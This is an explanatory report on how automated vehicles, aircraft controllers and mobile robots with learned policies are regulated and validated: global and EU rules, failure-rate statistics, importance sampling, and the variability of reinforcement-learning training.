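In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle standards, approved the first global rules for self-driving cars. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in the Korea Herald, the forum voted on identical requirements twice, once under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals and once under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition, and each member decides whether to turn the requirements into national law.

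UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member parties object within six months. With 62 parties, 13 objections would block it. UN officials expect it to take effect in January 2027.

The regulation covers systems that perform the whole driving task within a defined domain, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer does this through a safety case and an audited safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks). It probably could not justify the crash into the ladder by citing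 a better average record than human drivers, because the system must also avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects.

There is no single pass mark. A co-chair of the group drafting the rules for automated driving systems said they rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict test methods (quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026, a page in an archive of vehicle-regulation documents).

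Manufacturers must draw their evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and each provides different evidence about the planner. In simulation, engineers could vary the ladder's length, height, angle and lighting over ten values each and run all 10,000 combinations. These runs would not show how the planner handles a hanging chain that nobody had modelled, and they would mislead if the simulated sensors were unrealistic, so the manufacturer must also show that its simulator is credible. A track test uses a real ladder and real sensors, but engineers can repeat it only a limited number of times. On public roads, the van will meet objects that nobody planned for, but it may not meet a projecting ladder for months.

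Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes provisions that require assessors to check the combined coverage of all three sources. Manufacturers must define how they measure coverage of the operational design domain, set a target and include critical situations and system failures. Coverage here means coverage of driving situations, so it remains meaningful for a neural network, unlike the structural coverage of code in DO-178C. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, and its claim that miles driven are "not evidence" goes further than the provisions it quotes.

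Assessors also run their own tests. The European Commission says in a proposed explanation of the rules, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that assessors may choose scenarios based on the safety case and run them virtually. If they use the manufacturer's simulator, in which lorries have flat backs, they could miss the same problem as the developers.

### Whether the training method matters

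Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the regulation technology neutral. The van's manufacturer would have to make the same kind of safety case whether it had programmed the planner by hand, trained it to imitate drivers or used reinforcement learning. This avoids the difficulty EASA faces in writing separate requirements for each learning method, but it gives an assessor little guidance on whether a reward function or simulator was suitable.

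Members of the World Forum recognised this gap before the vote. A proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop safety-critical AI. The UN now has a working group on the subject, whose literature list includes all four standards described above, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group's formal document is due in June 2027. Until then, an assessor can ask how the manufacturer trained the planner but has no agreed UN method for evaluating the answer.

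### European and American approval

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles. Like the UN regulation, it combines a review of the manufacturer's documents and safety management with physical tests and checks on whether simulations are credible. It does not prescribe a training method.

In a footnote to its 2022 text, the European Commission offers 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may justify another measure. AFP reports that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each vehicle ran for 3,000 hours a year, that rate would mean about 2.4 deaths annually. Aviation limits each of roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per hour, so its combined limit is also about 10⁻⁷ per hour. However, this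 is a rate of accidents, each of which may kill many people, rather than a rate of individual deaths.

The EU scheme began with small production runs. According to recitals reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, it set a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, which the Commission decided to lift first for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system as well.

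In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no authority approves the design before sale. As of May 2026, the country had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving. In January, the road safety regulator NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global rules, partly to help it decide whether to use them domestically.

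### Robots with a separate stop

If the same planner drives a pallet-carrying robot in a warehouse, the relevant standard is *ISO 3691-4*, which covers driverless industrial trucks. Such robots typically carry a safety-rated laser scanner that monitors an area in front of them, called the protective field. As a simple form of runtime assurance, a separate circuit applies the brakes if a person enters the field, whatever the planner commands.

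The field has to be longer than the robot's stopping distance, which is

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, needs about 1.6 metres to stop. The engineers then add a safety margin.

ISO 3691-4 requires the system that detects people to reach performance level d, which corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. This figure covers faults in the scanner, its circuit and the brakes. It excludes the planner and is not a collision rate for the robot. If the planner steers towards a worker, the robot should stop in time, so a bad policy usually blocks an aisle rather than injuring someone. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots that work among the public, also grades protective functions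 this way, but some of these robots touch people deliberately and cannot simply stop whenever someone comes near.

The same method would not work for the van. At 50 kilometres per hour, with a half-second reaction time and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop. On a city street, the 21 metres ahead nearly always contain a parked car or a pedestrian, so a van that braked for all of them would hardly move. Its safety system has to predict which objects matter, which is much closer to what the planner does.

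The ladder would also be a hazard in the warehouse, where safety scanners often sweep a single horizontal plane about 20 centimetres above the floor. If the ladder sticks out from a trolley at chest height, the laser passes underneath it and the robot doesn't stop. The operator could ban projecting loads or install another safety-rated sensor. If the manufacturer instead relies on the planner to avoid projecting loads, the planner arguably becomes part of the safety function, which would have legal consequences in Europe.

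### The Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, manufacturers may assess most machines themselves but must involve an independent body for six high-risk categories. Two of the six concern machine learning, according to the European Parliament's summary: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For a complete machine, the independent body assesses only the embedded safety system.

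A warehouse robot with a conventional scanner and stop circuit would normally fall outside both categories, even if a neural network chose its route. It could fall into one or both if it relied on a learned detector to recognise people and stop for them.

It is less clear how the regulation treats a frozen policy. Cristal Standards (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. If the term covers only behaviour that changes after the product leaves the factory, a manufacturer could assess a network with fixed weights without outside help. If it also covers behaviour that evolved during training, the network falls into the self-evolving category. The company thinks the term is broader than many engineers would assume, but it has a commercial interest in more testing. A manufacturer can avoid the question by keeping the policy out of the safety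 function.

Pavement delivery robots do not fit neatly into either system because they share public space with traffic but are not cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), expert groups reporting to the World Forum concluded that these robots may need their own vehicle category.

### What remains of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. For AI in regulated products, how these requirements apply depends on which section of the act's Annex I lists the product's safety law. Manufacturers of products under Section A must meet the requirements directly, while for Section B the EU takes them into account when it writes technical rules for the sector. The laws for aircraft and road vehicles were in Section B from the beginning.

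In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that machine manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and other legal summaries report that the amendments also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for products in Section A. The later date matters for a robot that is legally a toy or a medical device. The van must still satisfy the vehicle rules, and the warehouse robot must still satisfy the machinery rules.

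| | Aircraft | Road vehicles | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure of a large aeroplane | No single UN figure; EU offers 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as a guide | Below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for an industrial truck's system for detecting people |
| Third-party approval | Required for large aeroplanes; many small drones exempt | Required in the EU and other type-approval countries; self-certification in the US | EU manufacturers assess most robots themselves |
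| Learned components | European guidance mainly covers supervised learning; reinforcement learning appears only in a consultation draft | Same safety case for any training method; UN guidance on AI due in 2027 | Usually outside the safety function; independent assessment in the EU if "self-evolving" and inside it |

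## How much testing a failure rate requires

Authorities ask for failure rates so low that most tests of an acceptable policy would produce no failures. Developers therefore need to know what they can conclude from a test record without failures, which depends mainly on the record's length.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its episodes, and the episodes are independent. The probability that it completes n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

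(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A policy that completes 100 benchmark episodes without a collision could therefore collide in 3% of episodes. At that rate, a robot that runs 50 missions a day would average 1.5 collisions a day.

If the flare policy made 10,000 simulated landings without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.03% at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any measured error rate, would give a looser limit of 1.2% from the same landings. For n landings, one failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If the developer retrains the policy after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

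The same formula works for hourly rates if the rate is constant, with n as the number of hours. The table applies it to the aviation limits, assuming a test fleet of 100 aircraft flying continuously.

| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Clean hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

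### Why tests alone cannot justify critical software

This problem predates learned controllers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run on average for more than 1.1 million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running together would take on average 114 years to produce one failure.

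The two NASA researchers then examined ways to shorten the test. One way is to find and remove bugs and predict the final failure rate from the improvement so far. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

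Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that fixing bugs improves a program's reliability more slowly over time. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and so can retraining a policy.

Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something about which an observer has stronger or weaker beliefs. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate, the probability that a system with t₀ clean hours will survive another t hours is

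t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running without a failure for as long as it already has. An observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure to give the system even odds of running for another billion.

A development method's past success adds only limited confidence in its next policy. If the method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A training recipe that had produced ten sufficiently reliable policies in ten projects would have a 92% chance of producing an eleventh. This figure assumes that somebody had established the reliability of the first ten.

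Aviation authorities rely on evidence about how software was developed. Littlewood and Strigini considered this insufficient when the wider risk analysis depends on a failure rate, because nobody has shown that the software achieves that rate.

### Road miles

Car accidents are much more frequent than aircraft system failures, but deaths per mile are still rare. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, by the zero-failure formula, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

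Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the same fleet. For a 5% improvement, the test would need 215 billion miles.

In a mailing-list reply titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Peter Bishop (2016) of the firm Adelard suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. He estimated that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Kalra and Paddock's figure is 1.6 million for crashes reported to the police or other authorities. Both figures assume no crashes during the test, but Google's cars had already had 11 in 1.3 million miles,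 seven of them too minor to require a report. A low crash rate is also only indirect evidence of a low death rate, because the proportion of crashes that kill someone could differ between driverless and human-driven cars.

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in only six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. The 8,000 robotaxis that AFP counted in 2025 could cover that distance in about six months if each drove 3,000 hours a year at 25 miles per hour. However, they belong to different companies and run different software, so their miles cannot be combined as evidence for any one system. Collecting evidence this way also exposes the public to the risk.

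### What simulated trials measure

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to a test of 3 billion hours. With 1,000 computers, each simulating flight 1,000 times faster than real time, the flare team would finish in about four months. Butler and Finelli assumed in their estimates for flight control that testing an input takes as long as processing it in flight, so this part of their argument is out of date.

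But the team would have measured the failure rate only in the simulator. Suppose that once in a million flight hours, standing water corrupts the real aeroplane's height reading and the policy pushes the nose down. If the simulator contains no standing water, the policy could pass the test and still fail 1,000 times as often as the limit allows. To rule this out, the team would need to know that the simulator includes every dangerous condition that occurs more often than about once in a billion flight hours. Establishing that from flight records would take as many hours as testing the policy in the air.

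Even in a perfect simulator, the trials must come from the *operational distribution*, meaning each condition occurs as often as it does in service. Suppose a robot collides in 10% of its missions on wet floors and never on dry ones. A test split evenly between wet and dry floors would give a collision rate of 5%. But the true rate is 0.1% in a warehouse where 1% of missions cross a wet floor, and 8% in a cold store where 80% do. Developers who randomise conditions evenly during training to make a policy robust cannot use the same mixture to estimate its failure rate.

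### Importance sampling

Developers can estimate a rare failure rate with fewer trials if they deliberately simulate dangerous conditions more often and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Let P(x) be the probability of conditions x in service and Q(x) their probability in the test. The estimated failure rate from N trials is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] · f(xᵢ),

where f is 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it does not. The ratio P/Q is the weight of a trial. A failure in conditions that the test made 100 times too common counts for one hundredth.

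Suppose one landing in 10,000 has a severe gust, and the flare policy fails in 10% of those landings and in no others. Its failure rate is then one in 100,000. The team simulates 1,000 landings and puts a severe gust in half of them, so each of these has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of the 500 gusty landings fail, the estimate is

50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵,

which is correct. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about 5 million landings to match it.

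The estimate misleads when the test rarely includes conditions that cause many of the real failures. Suppose the same policy also fails in one calm landing out of 20,000, which raises its true failure rate to six in 100,000. The 500 calm landings in the test have a 97.5% chance of containing none of these failures. The team would then report one in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate, with a small estimated error. In the remaining 2.5% of tests, a calm failure appears with a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to more than 30 times the true rate. These low and high estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but the team runs only one.

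*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the test produces many failures. A common precaution is to mix some ordinary conditions into Q so that every possible failure has some chance of being sampled. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does this for the Go2, a four-legged robot whose original policy failed in about one run out of 2,800. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 runs to observe 100 failures. But mixing does not help if the sample is too small, as in the flare example, where half the test landings were already calm.

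Long tasks add another difficulty because, if the team changes the gusts at every time step, the weight of a landing is the product of the weights at all its steps. A weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives the landing a weight of almost 14,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses this by making the test distribution depend on the current state. It might, for example, add a gust only when the aeroplane is already low and slow. On four simulated systems, this method gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

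*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a finite number of trials. Such a bound cannot correct for a wrong P. If severe gusts actually occur in one landing out of 1,000, the original estimate is ten times too low. Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures and does not by itself give a failure rate.

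### Comparing robot policies with few trials

On physical robots, researchers usually have too few trials to study rare failures. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that 10 to 60 trials per setting is usual, and the number is small because someone has to reset the scene after each one. Researchers may also be tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop when one policy appears to be ahead. An ordinary significance test allows a 5% chance of a false positive when it is run once, at a planned sample size. Repeating the test after every trial creates more opportunities for a false positive, and in simulations by Snyder and colleagues the false-positive rate rose above 5%.

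Their alternative, STEP, allows repeated checks. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-positive rate in advance. STEP divides that rate among the planned trials and calculates which success counts justify stopping at each point. When two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, STEP could tell them apart after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the chosen maximum. It reached no decision on two other policies that succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each. The robots had learned by imitation, but the test uses only successes and failures, so it also works for reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to more detailed scores.

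Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, reduce the number of physical trials by adding simulated ones. They run some trials both in simulation and on the robot, and use the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulations:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average (real − simulated) in the paired trials.

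If a policy scores 88% in simulation and 80% in reality on the paired trials, the simulator overestimates its score by 8 points. If the policy then scores 90% in 1,000 simulations, its estimated real score is 90 − 8 = 82%. The simulator can be inaccurate, as long as its results rise and fall with the real ones.

For a robot arm that moved toy kitchen items, Badithela and colleagues used 60 paired real and simulated trials and up to 700 further simulations. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. By their measure of trials saved, matching that interval with physical trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. In another experiment the correlation was close to zero and simulation did not help. Extra simulations stop helping once most of the remaining uncertainty comes from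 the paired differences, which in one experiment happened within 5,000 runs.

These methods are useful for choosing between policies, but they do not show that a policy is safe, because even a policy that fails 5% of the time could complete 60 physical trials without a failure.

### Starting from prior evidence

Developers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with the test results. But the method normally needs a complete *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no observed failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

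*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic result, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a delivery robot fails in at most one mission out of 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails in at most one out of 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 80% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above one in 1,000, where a clean record does least to separate them. After n clean missions, the confidence is

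0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ),

which reaches 95% at about 1,730 missions, compared with 3,000 under the zero-failure formula. The prior belief has to be stronger than the claim. If the assessor had been 80% confident only of one in 1,000, no number of clean missions would raise that figure in the worst case.

Even with 80% prior confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, an aircraft would have to fly 1.7 billion hours without failure before anyone could claim a rate of 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore helps much more with moderate targets than with the strictest ones.

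Some methods can also carry test evidence over to new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that is tested in autumn and winter and then operates in spring and summer, which the method assumes are no more dangerous. Similar methods exist for updated software, but they need an argument that the update did not make the system worse, which is hard to provide for a retrained network.

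### Limiting exposure and asking less of the policy

An operator can also begin with few vehicles and add more as failure-free hours accumulate. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run 1,000 hours without failure has a 91% chance of running another 100 without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this approach called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. Deploying in stages limits the harm from a bad learned policy, but the people exposed first still face the greatest uncertainty.

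Engineers can instead design the system so that the policy does not need an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that limited claims for safety-critical software to a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand at best. Plants that needed a lower probability had to add separate protection. Demonstrating a probability of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is practical for many systems.

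Suppose a learned flight controller issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and a separate monitor misses one dangerous command in 100,000. Multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁹ undetected dangerous commands per hour, but only if the monitor catches the controller's dangerous commands as reliably as it caught those in its own tests. Heavy rain, for instance, may cause both to fail. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

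The developer could test the monitor on the policy's own dangerous commands. Showing a miss rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 dangerous commands. If the policy issues one every 10,000 hours, collecting that many would take 3 billion hours.

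## Training experiments: unstable results, narrow environments and wrong goals

Failure tests evaluate finished policies, but researchers have also studied how training produces good and bad ones. They change one thing about the training, such as the random seed, the set of environments or the position of the goal, and compare the resulting policies. Nearly all of these experiments use video games or standard simulated robots, where training a hundred policies is practical.

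### The same settings with different seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm, code and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016 for the difference, small enough for a researcher to claim that one group used a better algorithm. There are 126 ways to make such a split, and the p-value would mean much less if they had chosen one for its large difference. But researchers at the time often averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best ones, so an equally misleading comparison could easily have been published.

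Results also vary between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same settings on the same runner, and the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. The implementations differed in details that papers often leave out, such as how they updated the network that estimates returns. An assessor who knows only that a developer used TRPO therefore doesn't know which procedure produced the policy.

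*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) tested published rankings by training each algorithm 100 times on a benchmark of Atari video games. Rankings based on the usual handful of runs could reverse with more runs, and dependable comparisons needed 50 to 100. Few researchers can do that many. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, used 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks to measure how much each extra run helps. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score in either direction. With three seeds it extended 40%, and with five 22%. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with ten seeds.

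Many researchers now report the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it when testing policies on modified Atari games, so that a few unusually good runs don't inflate the score. This makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but it also discards the worst quarter of the runs, so an algorithm that fails in 25 runs out of 100 could have the same interquartile mean as one that never fails.

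Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance varies between training runs, using 100 runs on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, failed. These failures fell outside the range usually reported, the average plus or minus one standard deviation.

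Tanaka and Mahmood measured variation as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a percentage of the range of possible scores. The gap never exceeded 5% in their supervised learning experiments. On 21 tasks that four reinforcement learning algorithms could all learn to some degree, the gap near the end of training averaged 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC, another common algorithm. It averaged 11% for TD-MPC, which also learns a model of how the task responds to actions. The newer TD-MPC2 had slightly higher average scores but a wider gap of 17%. Better algorithms have therefore reduced the variation, but not to the level of supervised learning. These percentages may not apply to training in many simulations at once, which robot developers often do but Tanaka and Mahmood did not.

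There is little evidence from tasks closer to aerospace and robotics. *GzDRL* (2026) trained policies for a hovering task in Gazebo, a robot simulator. Five runs with the same seed produced identical weights, while five runs with different seeds produced different policies, whose returns had a standard deviation of 7% of the average. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested policies on a real low-cost robot arm, though these policies had learned by imitation. For one policy type, SmolVLA, the seed mainly affected whether the arm started moving at all. For another, ACT, policies from different seeds differed no more than chance would explain.

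### Measuring dispersion and worst-case risk

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate two properties that an average hides. *Dispersion* is how widely the results vary, which they measure by the width of the middle half. *Risk* is how bad the worst results are. They measure it by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of results:

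CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the value that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. Both measures can describe changes during one training run, differences between training runs, or differences between episodes of one frozen policy.

Consider policy B again, the robot that earns 100 in 99% of episodes and crashes for −500 in the rest. The middle half of its results are all 100, so its dispersion is zero, the same as for the cautious policy A. But the worst 5% of its episodes consist of the 1% that crash and another 4% that succeed, which gives a CVaR of

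(1 × (−500) + 4 × 100) / 5 = −20.

Policy A always earns 80, so its CVaR is 80. CVaR therefore favours A, although average return favoured B. However, if B crashed only once in a million episodes, its worst 5% would average almost 100, and CVaR would favour B too. So the fraction α has to be close to the failure rate that matters, and estimating CVaR then takes as many episodes as counting failures.

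Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robot tasks and tested every final policy in 30 episodes. SAC and TD3 had the best median returns during training, but their final policies ranked relatively poorly on dispersion and risk. A developer who chose an algorithm by its typical return could therefore end up with a less dependable policy. Thirty episodes are too few to reveal rare accidents, so the ranking reflects only ordinary bad results.

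### Why small differences grow

Small numerical differences can grow during training because the policy generates its own data, whereas supervised learning uses a fixed dataset. Suppose the networks controlling two delivery vehicles begin with slightly different weights. One vehicle happens to pass an obstacle on the left and reaches the goal, while the other tries the right and collides. The first then passes on the left more often, collects more experience of doing so and improves at it. The second learns to keep its distance. After thousands of updates, the two networks have learned from different data and drive differently.

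Chan and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in training records from Atari games. The scores behaved more like a random walk, in which each shock shifts all later scores, than like fluctuations around a steady trend.

Offline reinforcement learning removes this feedback, because every run learns from the same fixed log. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured the variance between seeds for four offline algorithms, on tasks that included a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 percentage points in success rate, which the paper describes as small, though a warehouse operator would still notice a difference of 5 points. The result fits the feedback explanation, but the tasks and algorithms also differ from those in the other experiments.

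Small differences also grow within a single episode, because the policy works in a closed loop. If each time step enlarges a deviation by 2%, a difference of 0.01 millimetres becomes 20 centimetres after 500 steps. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) varied a single weight in a trained policy for a simulated humanoid and measured the return over 1,000 steps. The return rose and fell irregularly as the weight changed. Falls make the return more irregular, because they end the episode and lower the return abruptly.

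### Policies one update away from failure

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how close trained policies are to such drops. They collected 600 policies from different stages of training, using three algorithms with 20 seeds each. For each policy, they computed 1,000 possible next updates, each from a different random batch of experience. They ran every updated policy from the same starting state in a simulator without random disturbances, so any difference in return came from the update alone. For many policies, some updates cut the return to less than half its most common value, and in the worst cases up to roughly 10% of updates did so.

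The failures were sudden. A simulated walker that failed moved almost exactly like a successful one until it misstepped and fell. Policies with similar average returns also differed in how easily an update could break them. One simulated hopper had a curved gait that was unstable but sometimes faster than the upright, very steady gait of another.

A frozen policy receives no more updates, so these percentages are not its failure rate in service. But the last update before freezing is as random as any other, so stopping training one step earlier or later could determine whether the policy works. Rahn and colleagues advise against simply deploying the final policy. A policy that fails after a tiny change to its weights is also a poor candidate for conversion to run on an aircraft's computer, although the experiments did not test such a conversion.

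Rahn and colleagues also tried to make policies more stable by rejecting some updates. Before accepting an update, their procedure simulates many possible next updates and estimates the CVaR of the resulting returns. It rejects the update if the CVaR falls too far. Policies trained this way for 40 steps were less likely to fail after a further update than policies trained without rejection. But the procedure needs many extra simulations for every step.

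*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) avoids this drawback by changing the critic, the network that estimates returns during training. The critic predicts the whole distribution of possible returns, and the algorithm discourages behaviour for which that distribution has extreme tails. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update, averaged over ten seeds; a lower figure means a more stable policy.

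| Simulated robot | Ordinary PPO | Rejecting updates (Rahn and colleagues) | Penalising extreme tails (Jabs and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |

The new method reduced the spread by 75% on Walker2D, but both methods made HalfCheetah less stable than ordinary PPO did. Jabs and colleagues think this is because PPO's critic already tracked the variation in returns fairly well on HalfCheetah (correlation 0.74) but poorly on Walker2D (0.20). A developer would therefore have to measure stability on the actual task before relying on either method. Neither team tested an aircraft model or a physical robot.

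### Memorised environments

A policy can also score well because it has memorised its training environments. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) trained policies on a single level of the game Zelda. These policies scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than random actions on new ones. Training on four levels helped only slightly.

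Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) report in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that Zhang and colleagues found similar memorisation in simple grid mazes. Starting each episode from a random position or adding randomness to the actions often failed to prevent it.

Cobbe and colleagues then measured how many training environments a policy needs. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end and dies if it touches an obstacle. A program can generate as many levels as needed. They trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, with the same amount of training for each. They tested every policy in 10,000 episodes on its training levels and another 10,000 on levels it had never seen, and repeated the experiment five times.

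Policies trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew but was still noticeable at 16,000. The policy trained on an unlimited supply of levels, which saw about 2 million different ones, did best on new levels. The number needed depends on the task. In a maze navigation test, a considerable gap remained even with 20,000 training mazes.

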